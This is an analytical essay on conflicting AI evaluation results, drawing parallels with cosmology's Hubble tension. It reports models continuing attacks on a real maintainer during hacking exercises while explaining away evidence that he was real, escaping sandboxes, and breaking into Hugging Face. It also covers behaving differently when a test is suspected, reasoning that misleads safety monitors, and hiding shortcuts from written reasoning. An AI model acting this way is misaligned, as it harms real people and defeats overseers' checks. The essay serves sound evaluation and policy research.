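With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. AISI counts preparing a further attack as continuing. Since the model continued in all 25 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 89%, the one-sided 95% confidence limit.

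When the researchers also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. AISI still finds it concerning that the order ever failed, though it notes that such instructions would normally come from the operator or user, not from a summary.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may itself lead a model towards the cautious answer.

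The errors in Mythos 5's answers all favored carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. It gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact a real person and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to seem invalid.

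Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. An AI grader judged that the new information the model received was evidence against this in 18 of 25 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for it in one.

### How far the replay separates the explanations

An attack rate that stays at 100% while the model's answers change is strong evidence against an innocent mistake. It is weaker evidence that the model knowingly chose to harm someone, because a model may be able to state a fact when asked but not consider it while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any reasoning about harm. A model that doesn't think about its victims is also dangerous, but reminders might help it more than they would help a model that has weighed the harm and accepted it, and Anthropic's reminders did help for a short time.

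The replay also started in the middle of an attack, so it measured whether Mythos 5 would continue an attack, not whether it would start one. This is one reason not to compare the replay's 100% with the 21% of original runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped.

Anthropic's and AISI's results seem to conflict. A single plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's reruns, while 16 clarifications made no difference in AISI's. This may be because Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, before the model had committed to its plan, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack already under way. The short-lived effect of Anthropic's reminders supports this explanation. Researchers could test it by inserting the same sentence at the same two positions in both transcripts.

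The incidents also differed. Anthropic's models were falsely told they had no internet access, which gave them some reason to think they were in a simulation, whereas AISI had deliberately provided access. The replay therefore can't show how much the false instruction contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

Even so, in both investigations, learning that a target was real had little effect on the model (Mythos 5 in the replay, and Opus 4.7), while an explicit order to stay away had a large effect. The evidence best supports the view that Mythos 5 tends strongly to carry on with a plan and explain away facts that stand in its way, but usually obeys a clear order, especially a recent one. This tendency also appears outside hacking exercises. When Anthropic gave models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't complete inside their restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs,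 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 70%.

### Better scores with two readings

To find out how common such attacks are, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each one two to five times per model. Every exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what reason it mainly gave when it didn't:

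| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

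The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to carry out an attack, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their behavior. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. The low scores may mean that the newer models behave better, or that they are better at noticing tests. In AISI's replay, models that suspected a test of their behavior generally didn't attack.

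A model may recognize that its surroundings are simulated without guessing that anyone is testing its behavior. It may then attack a fake target because doing so seems harmless, which can make it look more dangerous than it is. The same test can make another model look safer than it is if that model guesses it is being tested and behaves more cautiously.

Some arithmetic shows how much awareness could hide. If a model recognizes the test in a share a of its runs, and attacks at rate r₁ in those runs and r₂ in the others, its score is

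s = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test, so r₁ is zero. If Opus 5 recognized the test in 80% of its runs, its score of 1% would imply that it attacked in 5% of the rest. To match Mythos 5's rate of 60% when unaware, it would have to recognize the test in 1 − 0.01/0.60, or 98%, of runs. This new calculation suggests that awareness could hide a real problem in Opus 5, but could account for the whole improvement only if the model recognized the test in almost every run. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

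### Measuring awareness

The value of a is difficult to find. The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. But when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The true figure for awareness during the run could lie between these or outside them, because models don't write down everything they process and because a question can prompt a suspicion that wasn't there before.

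If Mythos 5 had recognized the test in 45% of runs and never attacked in those, it could have attacked in at most 55% of runs, but it attacked in 60%. So either it recognized the test in some of those runs only when asked, or it sometimes attacked despite recognizing the test. The margin is small, so this is only weak evidence.

Testers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. If a model behaves well in such runs, awareness of the test is a less likely explanation. Unlike cosmologists who use blinding, AI testers have to hide the test from the model they are measuring. This is especially hard in hacking exercises, which often contain simulated parts even when nobody is testing alignment. Outside hacking, AISI also could not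 rule out that awareness had changed the behavior of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 when it tested whether they would undermine safety research.

Another approach is to measure how often models suspect a simulation in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September safety document for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports that models stated that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. Because real sessions vastly outnumber tests, even this low rate could produce more mistaken statements than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 is a simulated test, and that the model calls it a simulation 89% of the time, the rate from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Among 100,000 sessions, there would be 89 correct statements and about 760 mistaken ones, so about nine in ten sessions that a model called simulated would be real. The example shows why AISI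 advises testers to take bad behavior seriously even when a model writes that nothing is real.

OpenAI also amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the evidence on evaluation awareness alongside the scores. The card tracks what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This is broader than recognizing a test, since a model might think about its grade in any task.

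### Conflicting results for the same models

OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but in AISI's exercises Astra attacked in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. By the simple rule, these rates are almost 9σ apart. Repeated runs of the same exercise are not fully independent, but the gap would still be 4.7σ if each exercise counted only once per model.

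In 89% of Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% of Sol's. Astra may have attacked more often because it correctly recognised that nobody could be harmed. If so, OpenAI's ranking could be right for real use and AISI's for simulated exercises. But Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and a model that ignores limits whenever it believes nothing is real will cause harm when that belief is wrong, as the summer's incidents showed. Comparing the two models only in runs where they didn't call the results fabricated could help test whether this belief explains the difference, but only about 33 of Astra's 300 runs would remain, too few for a precise answer. Those runs might also differ from the rest in other ways.

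Anthropic and AISI seem to disagree about Opus 5. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's figure for Opus 5 is 1%. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, the two results for Opus 5 are about 8σ apart.

Most of this gap probably comes from what the two bodies counted. Anthropic included any severe act, such as creating a fake identity, while AISI's 1% covers only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's exercises also had no solution within the rules, and the program that ran them tried to provoke bad behavior. Both bodies still found Mythos 5 the worst of the Claude models they compared. The absolute rates are much less reliable than that ranking, and neither rate is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack someone in ordinary use.

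Test awareness also complicates Anthropic's result. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only when they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 31% could therefore overstate the danger from Opus 5, while AISI's 1% could understate it.

### How training changes written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. This reasoning is useful, but it can mislead a monitor that trusts it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that looks for dangerous behavior, on the Mythos 5 transcript. With the written reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

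But removing the reasoning isn't always better. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused. Companies could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any transcript on which the two verdicts differ.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less reliable as evidence of how it behaves. If a developer penalizes the model during training whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it may be easier, because the shortcut still helps the model finish the task. The model can learn to do this without intending to deceive.

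In an invented example, a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. After training, it still takes 100 but mentions only 30. A tester who counts the mentions would wrongly report that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds.

Training may distort a model's written reasoning even if developers never penalize its contents. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that rewarding completed tasks could favor models that reach convenient conclusions, whether or not the evidence supports them. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5 and found milder kinds of biased reasoning in about 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had directly rewarded such reasoning. But the classifier could detect only bias that the model wrote down, so it would have missed any that no longer appeared in the text.

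Anthropic suggests another possible cause. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so a model that guesses during training that a task is simulated is usually right. It may learn to make the same guess when it is uncertain, including on the real internet.

Anthropic also regrets leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed within the rules. It had worried that these tasks made the model lazy. In a later comparison, it trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same midpoint. The version with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released version averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that training can reduce the visible bias. Testers would need to count harmful actions to show that it also reduces the behavior.

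Models may also be able to hide their reasoning when they try. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers told them to. It has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and most of the evidence comes from these tests rather than from normal use.

Measuring galaxies does not change them, so when the KiDS team improved its distance estimates, the old images remained a fair check on the new method. But an AI developer that finds a failure usually trains the next model to avoid it, which can make the original test much less informative. Anthropic has now made simulated versions of the summer's incidents a standard part of its pre-release testing. If similar exercises also enter training, a later model could score well because it has learned to handle, or to recognize, that kind of exercise. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some exercises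 out of training and by stating which tests they built after training finished, as OpenAI began to do for Astra in September.

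## What the cases share, and how to tell a bad measurement from a wrong threat model

In all six disagreements about AI systems, part of the conflict came from comparing measurements of different things. The rest is harder to explain and often has more than one cause.

| Subject | Conflict | Leading explanation | Evidence for it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | OpenAI faulted 0.9% of ChatGPT's responses; GAO got a workable attack plan from every chatbot | Wrong assumptions about the attacker, and different units of counting | Prewritten prompts failed where improvised ones worked | Whether the dangerous information came from answers that OpenAI's policy allows |
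| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | o4-mini resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks but helped Anthropic's simulated users | Different attacks and settings | Anthropic's simulated users could talk at length, sometimes under a permissive system message | Nobody has run both sets of attacks under one grading rule |
| Biology | AI made novices about 3.4 times as accurate on a computer but had no clear effect in the laboratory | Wrong advice, and the difference between single questions and finished tasks | 27 of 77 people used a wrong combination of DNA pieces | Which step would hold back a real attacker |
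| Cybersecurity | Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step change; curl's lead developer called the hype marketing | One label for two abilities, finding flaws and exploiting them | A tenfold lead in exploiting known flaws, but one minor flaw found in curl | How many more flaws the model finds for the same money |
| AI research | Time horizons double every few months; developers release about 30% more software | Human bottlenecks, and test tasks with checkable answers | The same developers' gains shrink between saved changes and releases | How much AI speeds up a whole research program |
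| Attacks during tests | Opus 5 did serious harm in 31% of Anthropic's runs and 1% of AISI's | The two bodies counted different acts | AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code | How often the model would attack someone in ordinary use |

Chance is a poor explanation for most of these conflicts, which leaves biased measurements and threat models with false assumptions. A laboratory can correct a biased test on its own, but if the threat model is wrong, every laboratory may be running the wrong tests.

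### What each explanation predicts

Some simple algebra, which is new but uses nothing advanced, helps to tell the two apart. Suppose a benchmark gives a score x, which is the model's true ability θ plus a bias b. A trial with people gives a result y, which is the model's true effect φ plus a bias c. The threat model is the rule that predicts the effect from the ability. With the simplest possible rule, φ = kθ, the gap between the trial and the prediction is

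y − kx = (φ − kθ) + (c − kb) + chance

Here φ − kθ is the error in the threat model, and c − kb is the combined bias of the two tests. A new grader or a new set of questions changes b or c but leaves φ − kθ alone. The other predictions follow in the same way:

| Check | If a measurement is biased | If the threat model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the grader, scaffold or questions | The gap changes | The gap stays |
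| Split one laboratory's data | The parts may disagree | The parts agree |
| Calibrate against known answers | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| Compare independent tests of the same quantity | They disagree | They agree |
| Vary the attacker's skill, or supply one step | The gap changes little | The gap follows the change |

The last check is the most informative about threat models, and testers rarely do it. In the biology trial, researchers could have given some novices the correct pieces of DNA from the start. If those novices had done much better than the others, choosing the pieces would have been the bottleneck.

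Testers learn most by changing one component at a time. Suppose two laboratories score a model at 30% and 50%, and the lower-scoring one tries each of the other's components separately. The other laboratory's scaffold raises the score to 42%, its grader to 34% and its computing budget to 33%. These increases add up to 19 points, so the differences in procedure explain almost all of the 20-point gap. If they added up to only 6 points, either some components would help only in combination (a bigger budget may help only with a better scaffold) or the laboratories would differ in some way that nobody had listed.

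A gap that persists after a check for bias is evidence against bias only if the check was precise enough to detect a change. If a new grader narrows a 20-point gap by 2 points, with a standard error of 8, the true change could be as large as 18 points, and the original grader could still account for nearly all of the gap.

### When independent methods agree

In *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant*, Gueguen (2022) calls changing one thing at a time "systematic replication" and argues that it must come before any appeal to robustness, the agreement of a result across different methods. On this view, a discrepancy is a crisis only when it is residual, meaning it remains after scientists have made adequate efforts to find and reduce every source of error.

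Similar methods are useful here because we can use their disagreements to work out where to look, which we can't do with methods that have nothing in common. When Wendy Freedman's group compared distances from red giant stars with distances from Cepheids, the two agreed very well for 28 galaxies but disagreed for the ten supernova host galaxies that both methods had measured, so something about those ten galaxies or their observations deserved attention.

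Agreement between methods can also mislead. In 2019, a team measured the Hubble constant from quasars whose light bends around massive galaxies, and got 73.3. This was close to the value from Cepheids, and because the two methods use different objects and physics, many cosmologists took the match as strong evidence of a crisis. Later analyses relaxed an assumption about how mass is spread within the bending galaxies and added more galaxies, and the value dropped to 67.4, with an uncertainty of about 4. By the simple rule, that is only 1.5σ below the distance network's 73.50, so the method is now compatible with both sides of the dispute. Because the assumption and the sample changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

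Gueguen concluded in 2022 that there was no crisis yet. That conclusion is harder to defend now, because astronomers have since left out the distance network's methods one at a time, and the gap remained each time. But they still haven't agreed on why the Chicago group gets a lower value.

Scientists also mean different things by robustness. *The Disunity of Robustness* (Forgione, 2025) shows that this allows both sides of the Hubble dispute to claim it. Astronomers who measure nearby galaxies point out that different instruments and objects give the same answer, while cosmologists who use the microwave background point out that their answer is stable when they vary the parameters of the standard model. Better data from the James Webb telescope did not help settle the dispute, because it confirmed both the high value from Cepheids and the lower value from red giants.

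The biology dispute has the same structure. Someone worried about AI can say that it helped novices on most of the benchmarks, while a skeptic can say that none of the five laboratory tasks showed a statistically significant effect. Both patterns are robust in some sense, but neither shows which kind of test better predicts a real attack.

Forgione proposes starting with small comparisons and working up to larger ones. Astronomers would first vary the likely errors within one method, then compare similar methods, then independent ones, and finally the nearby universe with the early universe. The stage at which a result fails shows where the disagreement enters. AI evaluators could start with one laboratory's scaffolds and graders, move on to other laboratories and benchmarks, and finally compare benchmarks with human trials. Forgione warns that the procedure won't settle the Hubble tension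 by itself, partly because astronomers have few independent starting points for their distances.

### Why a failed prediction does not identify the fault

None of these checks can detect a bias that every available benchmark shares. Replacing one benchmark with another would not change the result, and the bias would look exactly like an error in the threat model.

This is an example of a general problem that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described in the early 20th century. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, scientists also need assumptions about their instruments and everything else that could affect the result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," as Duhem wrote in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination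 of Scientific Theory*.

The forecast that AI would help novices in the laboratory relied on at least four assumptions: that the models gave correct advice, that participants asked for it and followed it, that good answers to separate questions are enough to complete a whole task, and that missing knowledge was what held novices back. The disappointing result is evidence that at least one of these is false, but it doesn't show which, so someone who is sure of any one of them can always blame the other three.

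There is no general rule for deciding whether the measurement or the threat model is at fault. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. It did not exist, and Mercury's orbit went unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. Evaluators who always blame poor elicitation for a weak result will sometimes be right, but they may also spend years looking for a hidden capability that does not exist.

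Researchers can sometimes choose a comparison that rules out one explanation for a disagreement. *No-go guide for the Hubble tension* (2024) notes that a gap between measurements of the Hubble constant could always come from either new physics or an error in the assumed brightness of supernovae. The study therefore examines a quantity that astronomers can calculate from apparent brightness and redshift alone. A tension in this quantity can't come from the assumed brightness, which leaves new physics or redshift errors caused mainly by the motions of nearby galaxies. AI evaluators do something similar when they compare two models using one grader, because any leniency that applies equally to both models cancels out.

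### New predictions and their limits

The usual reply to Duhem is that the competing explanations predict different results for tests nobody has done yet. Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, note that theorists can nearly always adjust a theory to fit known data, so a good fit may show only how ingenious they are. A successful new prediction is much better evidence. Supporters of the Big Bang theory predicted leftover radiation from a hot early universe about a decade before astronomers found it in the 1960s, at close to the predicted temperature. Most astronomers then quickly abandoned the rival steady-state theory.

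A similar test could help distinguish between the two main explanations of the cloning result in the biology trial. If bad advice was the main obstacle, novices using better models should choose the right DNA more often, and their completion rate should rise from 16% towards the 32% estimated earlier. If manual skill was the main obstacle, they should still choose the right DNA more often but then fail at the bench, and the completion rate should stay near 16%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 32% and the internet group's 18%, which would make it roughly twice the size of the original trial.

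A prediction can also count as new if it concerns facts that were already known but not used to build the theory. Ferreira and colleagues give Mercury's orbit as an example, since Einstein did not design general relativity to fit it. This is helpful for AI because, after a company withdraws a model, researchers can still predict what they will find in stored transcripts they haven't examined.

However, a new explanation doesn't deserve belief just because it removes a conflict. Cortês and Liddle (2023), in *On dataset tensions and signatures of new cosmological physics*, show that this is only part of the calculation. Rearranging the definition of the Bayes ratio R gives the factor by which two datasets, A and B, together favor a new model over an old one:

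Z_AB(new) / Z_AB(old) = [R(new) / R(old)] × [Z_A(new) / Z_A(old)] × [Z_B(new) / Z_B(old)]

In an invented example, researchers replace a single cyber capability with two, and R rises from 0.1 to 1. Removing the tension favors the new model by a factor of ten. But the new model makes vaguer predictions, so each set of results alone is only a quarter as probable as before. The overall factor is 10 × ¼ × ¼, or about 0.6, so the evidence slightly favors the single capability.

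According to *The Hubble tension* (2026), the simplest changes to the standard model of cosmology, such as slightly curved space or extra light particles, mostly widen the uncertainties and still don't fully remove the conflict.

Duhem's problem also applies to every new test. If novices in a second trial did no better, defenders of the bad-advice explanation could say that the participants had written poor prompts. Stating beforehand which results would count against each explanation makes such excuses harder to make, but it can't rule them out.

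### Where the comparison with cosmology fails

Cosmologists can use the standard model to convert the microwave background into an expansion rate and compare it with the distance ladder's, but no agreed equation converts a benchmark score into an amount of harm. The constant k in the algebra above stands in for a verbal argument that people dispute. Even the 2.3σ gap between the two biology studies is a tension only for someone who expects AI to multiply success by the same factor on a computer and at a bench.

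AI models also change between tests, and a company may withdraw one before anyone has found out why its results disagreed.

Astronomers have reputations to defend, but no company's revenue depends on the value of the Hubble constant. An AI developer can lose revenue if its model looks too dangerous to release, and may benefit if a rival's model does. Outside evaluators rely on developers for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

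Finally, cosmologists can leave a conflict unresolved for decades, but a company with a finished model, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, may have only weeks.

### An evaluation network

Some of these problems would be smaller if laboratories worked together as Casertano and colleagues did on the distance network. The following design is a new proposal:

1. **Target.** Members write down one threat model and one quantity to estimate, including the attacker's skill, patience and budget.
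2. **Baseline.** Developers, government institutes and independent groups vote on tasks, scaffolds and graders before anyone runs a test. Methods that lose the vote become variants. If a group declines to join, the network uses its published results anyway.
3. **Anchors.** Every laboratory first tests the same few open-weight models. Their weights never change, so differences in their scores reveal differences between the laboratories.
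4. **Swaps.** The laboratories exchange one component at a time and store every transcript.
5. **Combination.** Analysts pool the results question by question and leave out each component in turn, as the distance network did.
6. **Publication.** Members publish the result whatever it is, along with any dissent and at least one prediction for a test that nobody has run.

The anchors are the weakest part of the plan. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and in the governments' joint tests a bigger computing budget made little difference to their results. Two laboratories could therefore agree closely on the anchors and still elicit very different performance from a stronger model. They would need to repeat some of the swaps on each new closed model.

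The network also couldn't find an error that all its members share, and requiring everyone to use the same baseline might create such errors. Keeping the variants in use reduces this risk. Developers might also vote for tests that their own models pass, so independent members should hold a majority of the votes.

### Checking transcripts

Parts of this already exist. Evaluators increasingly use log analysis: they systematically examine the record of everything an AI agent received, did and produced, instead of only its final score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples of what scores alone did not show. Some agents had found the answers to hacking puzzles on blogs, which inflated their scores. In other cases, a faulty scoring program made good models look worse than they were.

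Their main example is an airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following company policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined the transcripts of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and mistakes in the database. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

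These averages correspond to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10.0 out of 25, so the models had almost never completed a faulty task reliably, as expected if those tasks were impossible to pass. But the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every model failed, and dropping hard tasks raises the average even when the tasks are sound. They reduced the risk of dropping sound tasks by hiding the original grade from the AI judges and then checking each task themselves. Another group had also found many of the same faults.

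The transcripts showed a second problem, which better tasks alone would not have fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often. That figure rests on only 13 questions, but it would matter more than the score to an airline that expects persistent customers.

Critics object that log analysis relies on AI judges, which can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is often true, but Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's own account of them, so the judges need checking. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on transcripts that weren't used to write the judges' instructions. They also call for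 a public register of each benchmark's known faults, which an evaluation network could maintain.

### Access for outside testers

A network would need better access than outsiders usually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

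Tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

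*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The first attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

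In November, OpenAI announced a larger program with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Transluce's review is close to what the network would do, since it checks the tests as well as the model.

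*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that critics say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators are limited to narrow subjects and cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

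The terms for publication are more encouraging. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would at least tell readers that something is missing.

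The program is weakest at resolving disagreements, because the four organizations mostly study different subjects. If Apollo found no sign of models undermining their controls, there would be no independent measurement to check that result against. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company employees'. Those comparisons are informative only if at least two groups estimate the same quantity.

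Access also achieves little if companies ignore what outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* identified 179 findings of significant risk in outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so they probably ignored a smaller share. But outsiders can't use an unannounced fix to work out whether the original finding was right.

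### Acting before the conflict is resolved

Even a good network would sometimes leave a conflict open when a company has to decide. Suppose a new model does very well on biology benchmarks, but a trial finds that it barely helps novices. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's experts consider three explanations:

| Explanation | How likely it is | Chance that the model is dangerous if it is true |
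|---|---|---|
| The trial understated the effect | 30% | 50% |
| The benchmarks overstated the model's ability | 20% | 15% |
| The threat model is wrong, because novices lack manual skill | 50% | 4% |

The overall chance that the model is dangerous is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.04, or 20%. The company can release the model openly or restrict it to approved users, and its mistakes have very unequal costs. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a missed danger can leave a widely available model without adequate safeguards, monitoring or limits on access. A false alarm mainly costs some of the benefits of the model. In arbitrary units, the costs might be:

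| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 |
| Restricted access | 20 | 4 |

With a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is 20 for open release and 7.2 for restricted access. Restricting access is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. So the company should restrict access even though the explanation it considers most likely would make the model fairly safe. If the other two explanations kept their relative weights, the company would have to be about 98% sure that the threat model was wrong before open release became the better choice.

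The company can use the same figures to decide whether to run another test. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 5.3%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold. The company would restrict access whatever the result, so the test would be useless for this decision. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would lower the chance to 2.7% after a pass, and the company could then release the model. This would cut the expected cost from 7.2 to 5.9, so the test would be worth running if it cost less than 1.3 units.

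The answer also depends on who bears the costs. Suppose the 20 units for restricting a dangerous model consist of 4 in lost benefits and 16 in harm to the public that the restriction fails to prevent. A company that loses all the benefits but pays for only a fifth of any harm would face an expected cost of 4.0 for open release and 4.6 for restricted access. It would therefore release the model, even though the evidence and the 20% chance of danger are the same. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the costs before the test results come in.
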